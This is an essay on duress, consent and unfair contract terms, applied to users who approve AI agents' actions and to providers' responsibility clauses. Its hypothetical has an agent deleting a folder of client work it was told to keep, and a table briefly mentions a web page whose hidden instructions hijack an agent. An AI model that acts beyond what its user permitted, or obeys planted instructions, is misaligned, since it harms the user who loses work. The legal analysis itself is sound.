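A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, whereas an offer would make her better off if she accepts. Telling them apart requires a baseline to compare the proposal with. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what normally happens and what morality requires. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

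In the Times Travel case, the baselines differ in the opposite direction. The agency expected to keep receiving 300 tickets a fortnight, and measured against that expectation, the airline was threatening it. But the airline owed the agency only a month's notice, so a new contract was an offer if the baseline is what the airline owed.

Alan Wertheimer's two-part test is closer to what courts do. A proposal is coercive only if the other person has no reasonable choice but to accept it, and accepting leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the person making it. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer coerces her, even though she would rather pay than drown, because he owes her a rescue without payment.

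This is harder to apply to Times Travel than it first looks, because the agency had no right to more tickets but did have a right to most of the commission it gave up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that Wertheimer allows several baselines and chooses among them according to what is at issue. Lord Burrows gave the commission some weight, since he would have allowed the agency to cancel the agreement if the airline had known it owed the money. The majority gave more weight to the airline's freedom to stop dealing with the agency.

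A test based on rights also takes existing rights for granted. Nozick denied that employers coerce a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation, because the employers are acting within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, argued instead that an offer can be coercive if the person making it prevents the other from having better options. His objection matters for software because providers write the terms that define many of their own rights. If only those terms counted, a provider could rewrite them to give itself more to threaten users with. On Zimmerman's view, it would also matter whether the provider had made it hard for users to move their files elsewhere.

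### Why a lack of alternatives is not enough

People often agree to things because every alternative is terrible. If that made their consent invalid, a cancer patient couldn't authorize chemotherapy. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, use this argument of Wertheimer's to explain why circumstances alone don't amount to duress. Someone in such a situation especially needs the power to make binding decisions.

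Courts have followed the same principle in very harsh circumstances. Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability* includes a lawsuit over a Picasso that Paul and Alice Leffmann sold in 1938. They were Jewish refugees from Germany living in Fascist Italy, and they sold it for well below its value to pay for their escape. The Metropolitan Museum of Art later received the painting as a gift. In 2018, a federal court in New York dismissed a claim on behalf of Alice Leffmann's estate. As Kiener and Patterson explain, persecution had put the couple under great pressure, but the other side hadn't caused it.

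The amount of pressure doesn't determine whether consent is valid either. Kiener and Patterson discuss a pair of cases by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a customer wants to enter a struggling club's VIP area. In one, he threatens to stop coming if the owner refuses. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, so the owner feels the same pressure in both cases, and gives in. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid when the customer threatens to stay away, which he has a right to do, and invalid when he threatens to lie.

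Kiener and Patterson would go further and not require victims to show that they had no reasonable alternative. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to meet a deadline, and a supplier who demands five times the usual price. Overpaying and missing the deadline would be about equally bad, so refusing would be reasonable. They still consider this coercion, citing the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure and coercive burden. Pressure is the difference between the cost of refusing and the cost of complying, and burden is their sum. If overpaying costs €80,000 and missing the deadline costs €90,000, the pressure is only €10,000 but the burden is €170,000.

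The distinction is useful, but the example is doubtful. Nothing in it suggests that the supplier had promised the part at the old price or misled the manufacturer. The supplier resembles both the *Restatement*'s seller who merely discovers that a customer is desperate and the clubgoer who threatens only to take his business elsewhere.

Their main proposal is more persuasive. They argue that someone who obtains consent by improper means loses the standing to rely on it, whatever the other person's state of mind. This resembles the fair transaction model of informed consent, which also judges the party relying on the consent. For an AI agent, the proposal would shift attention from how the user felt to how the provider set up her choice.

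### "Freely given" consent in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent can be invalid even if nobody made an improper threat. Article 4(11) defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging whether consent was freely given to take "utmost account" of whether a service was conditional on consent to data processing it didn't need. The regulation's preamble adds that consent isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

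In Wertheimer's terms, the GDPR raises the user's baseline by giving her something close to a right to the service even if she refuses unnecessary processing. A company that turns her away for refusing leaves her worse off than the law entitles her to be. This is why a refusal to deal can undermine consent under the GDPR, though it usually doesn't undermine a contract.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered how the rule applies to a dominant company in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected that people could use Facebook only if they let Meta collect data about them from its other services and from outside websites. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* reports that a company's dominance doesn't by itself prevent its users from giving valid consent. But dominance is an important factor because it can limit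 users' freedom of choice and create a clear imbalance, and the company has to prove that they consented freely. The court also held that users who refuse the extra processing must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

In November 2023, Meta began requiring Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either to consent to the use of their data for advertising or to pay for a version without ads. In April 2025, the European Commission decided that this broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. The Act applies only to very large platforms that the Commission has designated. It uses the GDPR's definition of consent and also requires these platforms to offer an equivalent service that uses less personal data, which Meta's two options didn't include. The Commission also found that users couldn't freely consent to Meta's combining their data, according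 to BEUC's *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups' analysis* (2026).

Meta's best argument is that the court itself mentioned a fee. If a company may charge people who refuse consent, then consent given as the alternative to paying must sometimes count as freely given. Lewis Silkin's *The end of consent less tracking by online platforms in the EU* describes the judgment as an apparent endorsement of this model, and Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, also reads it as letting dominant social media companies offer a paid version. Meta complained that the Commission was forcing it to change its business model and offer an inferior service. The fee argument is serious under the GDPR, since a free service still needs funding. But the court allowed a fee only where it is necessary and appropriate, and the argument doesn't show that Meta meets the separate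 requirement in the Digital Markets Act.

Meta then agreed to add an option. From January 2026, users could share all their data and see fully personalized ads, or share less and see less personalized ads. The European Commission said in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that Meta's social networks had never offered this choice before. It acknowledged Meta's commitment, but planned to gather evidence on the new model's effects and on how many people used it.

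BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argued in March 2026 that the new model still broke both laws, as well as the rules on unfair commercial practices. It said the layout and wording steered people towards full personalization. BEUC has filed complaints against Meta, and its analysis is not a ruling. Still, its objection shows that adding an option doesn't end the dispute, because a company can present a real alternative in a way that leads few people to choose it.

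### Four approvals under pressure

The table applies both standards to four situations that users of AI agents could face. Duress is mainly a contract doctrine, but under § 892B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, it also makes consent to an otherwise wrongful act ineffective. The GDPR's standard applies only to personal data, and only where a company relies on consent instead of another legal basis, such as needing the data to perform a contract.

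| Situation | Is it duress? | Is consent to data use freely given? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider offers the agent only with full access | Almost never | Doubtful for data the agent doesn't need |
| The provider locks a device or account until the user accepts new terms | Probably, if she has a right to what is locked and needs it urgently | Probably not |
| The agent stops halfway and requests wider permission | Only if the provider exploited or created the predicament | Not for access the job doesn't need |
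| An employer tells an employee to approve an agent's actions | Not for routine approvals | The standard covers only her own data |

**Full access or no agent.** A provider might offer its agent only to users who connect their storage, email and calendar. These users can't rely on duress, because the provider is only refusing to deal on other terms. A designer who wants her folders tidied can use another agent or do it herself. Even if there were no other agent, the Times Travel case suggests that an English court would not treat the provider's monopoly as enough for duress. Under the *Restatement*, it is improper for a municipal water company to threaten to cut a developer off unless he pays far more than similar customers. But an AI agent is not yet much like a water supply, and a provider that sets the same condition for everybody isn't singling anyone out.

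The GDPR is more useful to her. An agent that only sorts files doesn't need her calendar, so making the service conditional on calendar access would count heavily against the validity of her consent. The provider might have to offer a version with narrower access, perhaps for a fee. The provider could reply that a general assistant needs broad access because it is useful for combining information from many sources. This argument would be more convincing for an agent that manages someone's whole working day than for one that only sorts files.

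Neither standard covers a requirement that she let the agent delete files or spend money without asking. She would have to use the rules on unfair terms, where lacking a meaningful choice is one part of the test.

**A locked device or account.** Withholding people's property until they sign a contract is one of the oldest forms of duress. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a repairer refuses to return a machine, although the owner has paid, unless she orders more work. She could sue to get it back, but she needs it urgently and delay would be very expensive, so she can cancel the new contract. A company that disabled a user's own laptop until she accepted new terms for its built-in agent would be in much the same position as the repairer.

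The case of an online account is less clear, because the provider's terms may allow it to end the service and stop supplying the agent, as the airline could end its contract. Withholding the files she already keeps there is harder to defend. Courts might not treat files as goods, but using them as leverage could still breach the duty of good faith. Her claim would be weak if she had a month's notice and could download everything, and much stronger if the provider locked her out without warning two days before a deadline. The GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, but a company normally has a month to respond.

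If she accepts the terms, she should object soon after the pressure ends. Duress makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands unless she cancels it. She can lose the right to cancel by carrying on as if she had accepted willingly. Loral could wait until the last delivery because it reasonably feared another stoppage. Similarly, the designer could wait until she had moved her files, but she probably could not use the agent for another year before objecting. If the new terms also included consent to new uses of her personal data, that consent would be easier to challenge because losing the account is an obvious detriment.

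**A job left half done.** Two of the *Restatement*'s illustrations resemble the case of the designer's half-moved archive. In one, a builder who has agreed to dig a cellar unexpectedly hits solid rock and refuses to finish unless the owner pays a new price, which is nine times the original but reasonable for the extra work. If the owner agrees, he has to pay it. In the other, a builder starts digging and then refuses to finish unless the owner also hires him to dig a cellar elsewhere. If the owner agrees, he can cancel that second contract.

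So it matters why the agent needs her email. If the new storage service has unexpectedly sent a confirmation code to her inbox, the request is like the higher price for digging through rock. Even then, the agent needs only that message, not full access. A provider that designed the agent to request unrelated permissions once users could no longer turn back would be acting like the builder who demanded a second job, or the shipowners who waited until their customers had run out of time.

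Most real cases will probably fall in between. The agent meets an obstacle that better planning would have revealed before the first deletion, but nobody at the provider meant to trap her. The idea of duress fits these cases badly, because carelessness isn't a threat. Her approval is probably still valid, and for the reason Wertheimer gave, she may be glad that it is, since she can let the agent finish. But approving the email access doesn't mean she accepts the blame for needing it, so she could still complain if the provider was careless in letting the agent start a job it couldn't finish.

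The GDPR would help her challenge any consent to data use that the move didn't require, but not access that the agent needed, even if the timing was unwelcome.

Suppose a manager tells an employee to keep the company's AI agents running and complains whenever she holds them up. She approves nearly everything because she is afraid of losing her job. The law of duress has little to do with these approvals, because she isn't making a contract for herself, the files and money belong to the company, and an employer can generally tell its staff how to handle its property. If the company has authorized her to approve purchases, its suppliers can rely on her approval.

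Duress would matter if the company wanted something from her personally, such as a signed promise to pay for the agents' mistakes. The UK Supreme Court discusses a Canadian case, *Stott v Merit Investment*, in which a manager at an investment firm made an employee sign a contract to pay a client's debt. The employee had no warning, no chance to consult a lawyer, and good reason to fear for his job. The Ontario court would have treated this as duress if he hadn't later acted as though he accepted the contract.

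The GDPR's standard for freely given consent doesn't apply when an employee approves an agent's work on company files, because she isn't consenting to the use of her own data. The standard covers uses of her own data, such as recording how quickly she answers prompts. European regulators consider it unlikely that employees can freely consent to such uses in most cases, because they depend on their employer.

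So neither doctrine covers an ordinary instruction to keep approving. Her clicks may give the agents all the authority they need, but those clicks are poor evidence that anyone independently checked the work. A company that made it so hard for her to refuse could not reasonably cite them as proof of human review, or blame her for failing to stop an action.

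## One-sided terms and unconscionability

Even if the designer signed up for her agent under no pressure, on a page that met every rule about notice and assent, the terms could still leave her with nearly every loss. Courts can refuse to enforce such terms if they are unfair enough. In the United States and Canada, courts do this mainly through the doctrine of unconscionability, which covers one-sided terms that someone accepted with little real choice. In the EU and the UK, legislation on unfair terms gives consumers similar protection.

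None of these rules requires an improper threat, so they can help people who couldn't prove duress, but they apply only if the terms themselves are unfair.

### A stereo and four years of furniture

The standard American account of unconscionability comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Williams had been buying household goods from the store on instalments since 1957. An obscure clause in the store's printed form spread each payment across all her purchases, so she kept owing something on every item until she had paid for all of them. By April 1962 she owed only $164. She then bought a stereo for $514.95. When she soon missed a payment, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. The store knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because it had noted the amount on the back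 of the stereo contract.

A lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help her. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. He held that courts can refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favour the other. To decide whether she had a choice, a judge looks at all the circumstances, including her bargaining power, her education and whether the store hid important terms in fine print. The judge then considers whether the terms were fair when the parties made the contract, given the needs and practices of the trade.

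Lawyers now distinguish procedural unconscionability, a defect in how the parties reached the agreement, from substantive unconscionability, which is unfairness in its terms. Wright didn't decide whether Williams's contracts had both. He sent the case back because the lower courts had made no findings on the point.

### California's sliding scale

California courts require both kinds of unfairness to find a term unconscionable, but not in equal amounts. The harsher the term, the less has to be wrong with how the company obtained agreement, and vice versa. A contract that a customer can only take or leave already involves some procedural unfairness, so most sign-up terms have at least a little. But a fair term remains enforceable however badly the company presented it.

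In *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.*, from February 2026, the California Supreme Court considered an arbitration agreement that was very badly presented. Evangelina Yanez Fuentes had five minutes to complete a packet of forms when she applied for a job at a car dealership. The staff told her to hurry because the drug testing centre was about to close, and nobody mentioned that the packet contained an arbitration agreement. The agreement was a blurry paragraph of about 900 words, with 35 lines in three inches and one sentence of 214 words. She didn't get a copy. Years later, the dealership dismissed her after she asked for a short extension of her leave for cancer treatment. She sued, and the dealership sought to have her claim sent to arbitration.

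The trial judge had treated the tiny print as evidence of both an unfair procedure and an unfair term. The Supreme Court held that it was evidence only of an unfair procedure, because small type can surprise the reader but can't make a fair term harsh. An earlier decision had listed "fine-print terms" as potentially unfair in substance, but the court explained that the phrase referred to terms that are both hidden and unfavourable.

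The print still helped Fuentes. Because the procedure had been so bad, even slightly unfair terms might make the agreement unenforceable. Judges also had to examine the terms closely and resolve ambiguities against the employer that wrote them. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Legibility And Prominence Of Arbitration Provisions* (2026) points out that, as a result, if an agreement can be read as forcing only one side into arbitration, a judge no longer has to prefer a reading that would save it.

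Fuentes argued that her arbitration agreement was one-sided. She had to arbitrate every claim, while two later confidentiality agreements seemed to let the dealership sue her in court. Whether the terms were one-sided depended partly on whether the company's president had signed those later agreements, so the Supreme Court sent the case back. Chief Justice Guerrero dissented because she found nothing in the confidentiality agreements that allowed the dealership to avoid arbitration.

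The provider of an AI agent can't make a harsh clause fair by printing it in large type. Clear presentation still helps the provider, because a user then has to show that the clause is harsher than they would if it were hard to notice.

### An opt-out in tax season

In *Rios v. HRB Digital LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected H&R Block's argument that customers had a choice because they could have opted out of arbitration. Two customers of its online tax service had accused the company of passing details from their tax returns to Meta and Google. Both had ticked a box to accept its terms, next to a sentence that mentioned binding arbitration, and they didn't dispute that they had agreed. They had 30 days to opt out.

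Judge Edward Chen refused to send them to arbitration anyway. The terms ran to 21 single-spaced pages, with the arbitration agreement starting on page 15. Customers often encountered the terms at the height of tax season, when they faced penalties for filing late. The opt-out was buried in the same document, and customers had to repeat it every year to avoid the next version of the agreement. Someone who opted out also remained bound by any earlier agreement.

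Hardly anyone would have expected H&R Block's arbitration terms, though a customer might have expected arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same or coordinated lawyers made similar claims, only 20 cases could go ahead at first. Another 20 could start once all of those had ended, and later rounds took 50 at a time. The remaining customers couldn't file until their turn came. With 2,000 claims, there would be 42 rounds. If each took 120 days, which the terms encouraged but didn't require, the last would end after more than 13 years. Chen found a modest degree of procedural unfairness and a significant degree of substantive unfairness, which together were enough for unconscionability.

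The ruling may be overturned on appeal. In July 2026, H&R Block argued to the Ninth Circuit that Chen had ignored a binding precedent (Shaw, 2026, *H&R Block appeals ruling in tax data privacy class action*). In that case, *Mohamed v. Uber* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reversed an earlier ruling by Chen and held that a right to opt out defeated a claim of procedural unconscionability. Federal judges in California, Pennsylvania and New York have enforced H&R Block's agreement, relying partly on its opt-out.

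Chen answered that *Mohamed* dealt only with whether a contract is take-it-or-leave-it, and that oppression and surprise are separate grounds. He also cited several decisions in which California's appeal courts refused to treat an opt-out as a complete defence. Those decisions support him well because unconscionability is a matter of state law.

H&R Block's defence of the rounds is weaker. The company compares them to the test cases that federal judges use to manage large groups of lawsuits. But people in those lawsuits have already filed their claims, and the judge can change the schedule if a test case drags on. H&R Block's terms gave no arbitrator that power. The company also alleges that nearly 40% of the claimants' notices falsely stated that the person had used its online services in the relevant period. If so, it had good reason to screen the claims, but that doesn't justify making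 people with valid claims wait a decade.

If Chen is right about timing, the timing of new terms could matter for AI agents too. A provider might present them when a user opens the app to finish an urgent job. An opt-out somewhere in the settings would help the provider defend the terms, but a judge could still consider whether the user had a realistic chance to find and use it.

### The US$14,500 fee

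The Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) uses a similar two-part test with a lower threshold. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned C$400 to C$600 a week. In 2017 he started a class action, claiming that drivers were employees with rights under Ontario law. Uber's standard agreement required him to take any dispute to mediation and then arbitration under Dutch law, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. The fees to begin this process were US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year. The agreement didn't mention the fees, and Uber hadn't attached the rules that listed them.

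The majority held that a contract is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power led to an "improvident" bargain, one that unduly benefits the stronger party or harms the weaker. Bargaining power can be unequal because one party is desperate enough to accept almost anything, or because only one side can understand the terms. If the weaker party didn't understand a term, judges consider whether it defeats her reasonable expectations. Heller could not have guessed that a reference to a set of arbitration rules meant he would have to pay a fee he couldn't afford. The clause made his other rights worthless in practice, since he could enforce them only through arbitration.

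Uber proposed a stricter test that required the victim to show a grossly unfair deal, an overwhelming imbalance in bargaining power, a lack of independent advice and deliberate exploitation. The majority rejected it, partly because exploitation harms the weaker party just as much when it is accidental. This matters for standard terms that software presents to millions of people, because nobody at the company deals with any particular user.

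Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but on the narrower ground that a contract may not block access to justice. He thought the majority had greatly expanded unconscionability without explaining its limits, and that this would make contracts in general less certain. Justice Côté, dissenting, would have sent Heller to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the fees.

Girgis, in *The Expansion of Unconscionability* (2020), argued that the majority's test creates uncertainty because most standard forms could meet it. Any corporation that deals with the public knows more than its customers and uses terms they find hard to understand. Companies can adapt to legislation that lists what they may not do more easily than they can plan around a judge's sense of fairness. Girgis also doubted that Heller had clearly made a bad bargain, because Uber had resolved most of his more than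 300 complaints within 48 hours through its free internal process. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, adds that the majority cited American law as support but overlooked how much it varies by state. Many American courts require more than difficult wording, such as too little time to read the contract.

The majority had already answered some of this. It said that a standard form doesn't by itself prove unequal bargaining power, and that freedom of contract remains the general rule. Companies can protect themselves by explaining unusual terms clearly or making them less one-sided.

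The requirement of an improvident bargain probably limits the doctrine more than the critics acknowledge. Many standard forms are hard to read, but few require a worker to pay most of a year's income to make a complaint. The critics are right, however, that a word like "unduly" gives little guidance in less extreme cases, which will often include clauses about an AI agent's mistakes.

### Unfair terms in Europe and Britain

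The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13) covers consumer contract terms that the parties didn't negotiate individually. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Section 62 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has practically the same test but also applies it to negotiated terms. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands if it can work without that term.

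In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's highest court explained how judges should apply the test. To look for an imbalance, they compare the consumer's position under the term with her position under ordinary law without the term. To assess good faith, they consider whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that she would have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. The good-faith part is close to the American rule in § 211(3) of the *Restatement*.

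The legislation is based on the assumption that consumers are usually in a weak position, so a consumer doesn't have to show that the company rushed or confused her, although that would help. Judges generally can't use this legislation to review the price or the main subject of the deal if the wording is clear, but a clause about who pays for mistakes is usually neither.

These laws protect only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The designer uses her agent for her business, so probably neither law would protect her. In the UK, she might rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets a company's standard terms limit its liability to another business only if those terms are reasonable.

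### The terms of six AI services

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT with the European test. The study covered 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. For each service, two people separately answered 59 questions. Their answers conflicted in 29 cases, and in another 57 only one of them had reported anything. A colleague with experience of legal terms then went through the disputed passages with each pair until they agreed.

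None of the six providers promised any level of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers, and all of them could change the service without notice. They all made the user solely responsible for what she typed and what the model produced, and could suspend or close her account if either broke the rules. None explained how a user could control the output well enough to meet this responsibility.

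Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are potentially unfair under the directive. The output depends on the user's words, but also on the provider's training, filters and hidden instructions to the model, which the user can't change. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a consumer's rights when a company performs badly. The researchers were most confident about DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law, which they called unfair to consumers in the EU.

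This is a legal argument by researchers, not a court's decision. They left out advertising and most documents that weren't part of the contract. At least three of the providers have since updated their terms or policies. The researchers also acknowledge that many ordinary online services probably have similar disclaimers, which doesn't make the terms fair but suggests the problem isn't unique to AI.

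The study covered what users type and what models produce, not what agents do. Its argument about control is stronger for actions in one way, because a user can read a bad paragraph before she relies on it, but an agent may delete her folder before she sees anything. The argument is also weaker in one way, because permission prompts and access settings give her some control over actions that she doesn't have over the model's wording.

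### Clauses that make users answer for agents

Users accept responsibility for "all Actions" and promise Anthropic that directing its model to take an action won't break any applicable law or the company's policies. In an archived version of the terms, Anthropic made users responsible only for their inputs and didn't mention actions.

X told its users that from 9 October 2026 its terms would "better reflect" their responsibility for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Anyone who kept using X after that date accepted the change. OpenAI's terms for its personal agents also make the user responsible for what the agents do.

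In these clauses, "responsible" could mean either that the user must answer to other people for what her agent does to them, or that she can't hold the provider liable for harm to herself. The first meaning is fairly easy to defend if she chose the task, but the second would protect the provider even when its own software was at fault.

Anthropic's definition of "Actions" may not cover things the user has forbidden. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces the wording from May 2026 in *Agentic AI Actions and User Responsibility*. The definition covers things the service does "on your behalf" and "based on your Inputs". A user could argue that an agent doing what she had forbidden wasn't acting on her behalf. Anthropic could answer that the action was still based on her input, since the agent wouldn't have been running without it. A clause that expressly covered acts beyond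 the authority she gave would settle the question, but it would be much harder to defend as fair, because it would make her responsible for what she had tried to rule out.

ConductAtlas says users' liability for an agent's actions is "without settled precedent". It adds that product liability and consumer protection law may limit clauses that make users responsible, particularly in the EU. Until courts rule on these clauses, the arbitration cases are only a rough guide. Heller couldn't afford to bring his claim, whereas a responsibility clause may let a user sue but remove her grounds for doing so.

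### Who could have prevented the loss

A clause that makes the user responsible for everything treats very different mistakes alike. The table distinguishes five ways an agent could cause a loss.

| Cause of the loss | What the user could do | What the provider could do | Fair to leave the loss with the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She names the wrong folder | Check the name | Make deletions reversible | Usually |
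| She approves a clear, accurate warning | Read it and refuse | Limit how many prompts she sees | Often, but less so late in a long session |
| The agent misreads a clear instruction | Keep backups | Test the model and require confirmation | Rarely |
| A web page with hidden instructions hijacks the agent | Limit its access | Screen what it reads and block risky actions | Rarely, unless she ignored a specific warning |
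| The software ignores her "Always ask" setting | Very little | Fix the fault | No |

In Anthropic's own experiment, the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, which supports giving providers a large share of the responsibility. If ordinary use is at all similar, providers can prevent many losses by catching commands that users will miss. Providers also decide which protections are on by default.

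Providers still have reasonable arguments for these clauses. The user knows things that the provider can't, such as whether a folder contains rubbish or her only copy of a logo, and whether a client has allowed her to share a file. If she weren't responsible for her instructions, she could use an agent to harass somebody and then blame the software. Users who expected full compensation might also stop keeping backups.

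A provider that charges €20 a month also can't insure every user against every possible loss, and careful users would pay for careless ones. How serious this problem is depends on how often agents go wrong. If one user in 10,000 loses €3,000 in a year, full compensation would cost 30 cents per user that year. At one user in 100, the cost would be €30. The provider is best placed to know the real rate. A rare loss of €3 million would be much harder to include in the price.

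These arguments support making users responsible for what they ask for and setting some limit on how much a provider must pay. But they do little to justify making a user bear the loss from a fault that she couldn't have noticed and the provider could have fixed. Reducing her compensation if she kept no backup would address her carelessness more precisely.

### The designer's deleted folder

Suppose the designer told her agent to tidy her storage but keep all client work. The agent deleted a folder of finished logos without asking, and redoing them will cost her €3,000. The provider points to a clause that makes her responsible for all the agent's actions.

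A judge would first interpret the clause. If the clause used Anthropic's definition, the designer could argue that a deletion she had ruled out wasn't done on her behalf. A California court would have to resolve a real ambiguity against the company that wrote the terms, so she might win without proving that the clause was unfair. The case would be harder if the clause plainly covered every action, authorized or not.

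Under the test in *Williams*, she would have trouble showing that she had no meaningful choice. She could have sorted the folders herself or used a different agent, although using a different agent counts for less if every provider has the same clause. Judge Wright's standard of fairness also depends partly on the business practices of the time. The terms of the six services suggest that sweeping disclaimers are normal for AI products, and the provider would mention this. But such disclaimers can be common because customers don't read terms, and the judge would have to consider that too.

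California's sliding scale gives her a somewhat better chance. She can already show a little procedural unfairness because she could only take or leave the terms. If the clause was short and easy to find, she would also need to show that it was very harsh. She could argue that the provider designed the agent and chose when it would ask for confirmation, yet put the whole loss on the person whose instruction the agent ignored. California judges look for terms that shift risk unreasonably or unexpectedly, and this one arguably does. If the provider had buried the clause on page 15 or shown it to her in the middle of an urgent job, she could succeed with weaker evidence of harshness.

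In Canada, she could more easily establish unequal bargaining power, since she can't tell from the terms how often the agent ignores instructions and the provider may well know. The dispute would be about her reasonable expectations. She wouldn't expect to pay for the agent's disobedience, but she might not expect the provider of a €20 service to pay her €3,000 either. Lawyers could disagree about which expectation should count, and this kind of uncertainty worries Girgis.

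The European test would be the most helpful one if she were a consumer. Suppose her neighbour, a consumer, loses his family photographs in the same way. The clause takes away the claim he would normally have if the provider had failed to take reasonable care, and gives him nothing obvious in return. A provider dealing fairly could hardly assume he would have agreed to this in a negotiation. A court would therefore have good reason to find the clause unfair, at least where it covers the provider's own faults. The court might be less sympathetic if he had switched off every prompt after a clear warning about permanent deletion.

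Neither would automatically be paid if the clause were unenforceable. They would still have to prove that the provider broke its contract or was careless, and a good agent can make a mistake even when the provider has done neither. They might also face a separate limit on damages. Anthropic's cap, which ConductAtlas also lists, is about €120 for someone who pays €20 a month.

A cap that low can make a claim pointless, because bringing it would cost more than the user could recover. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's American users also give up class actions and must arbitrate unless they opt out by email within 30 days of creating an account. In *Fuentes*, the California Supreme Court read separate agreements together to see whether they were one-sided. A judge who did the same here would consider the responsibility clause, the cap and the ban on class actions together. Each might be acceptable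 alone, but the combination could leave a user with no practical remedy when the provider is at fault.

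## Agreeing to bear a risk

Even if a judge refuses to enforce the clause that makes the designer responsible for all her agent's actions, the provider can point out that she clicked "Allow" when the agent asked to delete the folder. "You approved it" could mean that she knew the deletion was dangerous, that she allowed it, or that she agreed to bear the loss if something went wrong.

A permission prompt usually has one button for knowing about a risk, allowing an action and agreeing to bear the loss, which tort law treats separately. Someone who crosses an icy car park may know that she could slip, but she hasn't excused the owner from gritting it. Someone who lends a friend her car allows him to drive it, but can still make him pay if he crashes it carelessly. Someone who signs a release agrees in advance not to hold another person liable for harm. She takes on the loss itself, sometimes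 with little idea of the danger.

"Assumption of risk", or *volenti non fit injuria* (roughly, "no wrong is done to someone who is willing"), is the legal defence that an injured person freely accepted a known danger. Judges worked out many of its limits in claims by injured workers, who often had to put up with a danger to do their jobs.

### Workers who knew the danger

Lamson painted hatchets for the American Axe & Tool Company and hung them on a rack to dry. When the company installed new racks, he complained that the hatchets were more likely to drop off and could now hit him. The superintendent told him, in effect, to use the racks or leave. About a year after the change, a hatchet fell on him. Writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, Holmes (1900) rejected his claim in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*. Holmes reasoned that Lamson had understood the danger better than anyone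 and "stayed and took the risk", and that his fear of losing his job made no difference.

English judges had already begun to move the other way. In *Yarmouth v France* (1887), an employer made a driver work with a vicious horse despite his objections, and it kicked him. The court allowed his claim, saying that "mere knowledge of the danger will not do". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the same approach in *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891). Smith held a drill while two men hammered it and a crane swung stones overhead. He knew this was dangerous and had complained about it before a stone fell on his head. Lord Watson thought the usual question was whether a worker had agreed that he, rather than his employer, would bear the loss, not whether he had rashly exposed himself to injury. Staying at work did not always prove such an agreement.

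Payne (1957) explains in *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* that, before that decision, English law presumed that a worker consented to any danger he knowingly faced without complaint. Afterwards, whether he had consented was a question of fact. Holmes's rule was harsher than the one the English courts had abandoned, because it applied to Lamson even though he had complained.

In *Bowater v. Rowley Regis* (1944), a council gave a refuse collector a horse that both sides knew was dangerous, and overruled his protests. The Court of Appeal held that he had not accepted the risk. Atiyah's *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria* (1965) quotes Lord Justice Scott's view that a person is truly willing only if he can choose freely, which requires that he know the full circumstances and feel no constraint.

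The courts differed partly because of the facts. Holmes stressed that Lamson's racks were a permanent condition of the job, whereas Smith's safety depended on how carefully other people loaded and swung the stones. But the judges mainly disagreed about choice. Holmes treated the fear of dismissal as one of a worker's motives for staying, while Scott thought that a feeling of constraint left the worker without a free choice. Contract law is often closer to Holmes, since hard circumstances alone don't amount to duress. Lord Watson provides the better objection to Holmes's ruling. Lamson agreed to go on painting hatchets, but there is no sign that anyone asked him who should pay if one fell on him.

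A later English judge, Diplock, refined this distinction by holding that a person must consent to the *lack of reasonable care* that may cause an injury, not just to the risk of injury. Another judge had doubted in *Dann v. Hamilton* (1939) whether someone could ever excuse negligence before it happened. On either view, a user who selects "Always allow" has permitted later actions but has not excused the provider for handling them carelessly.

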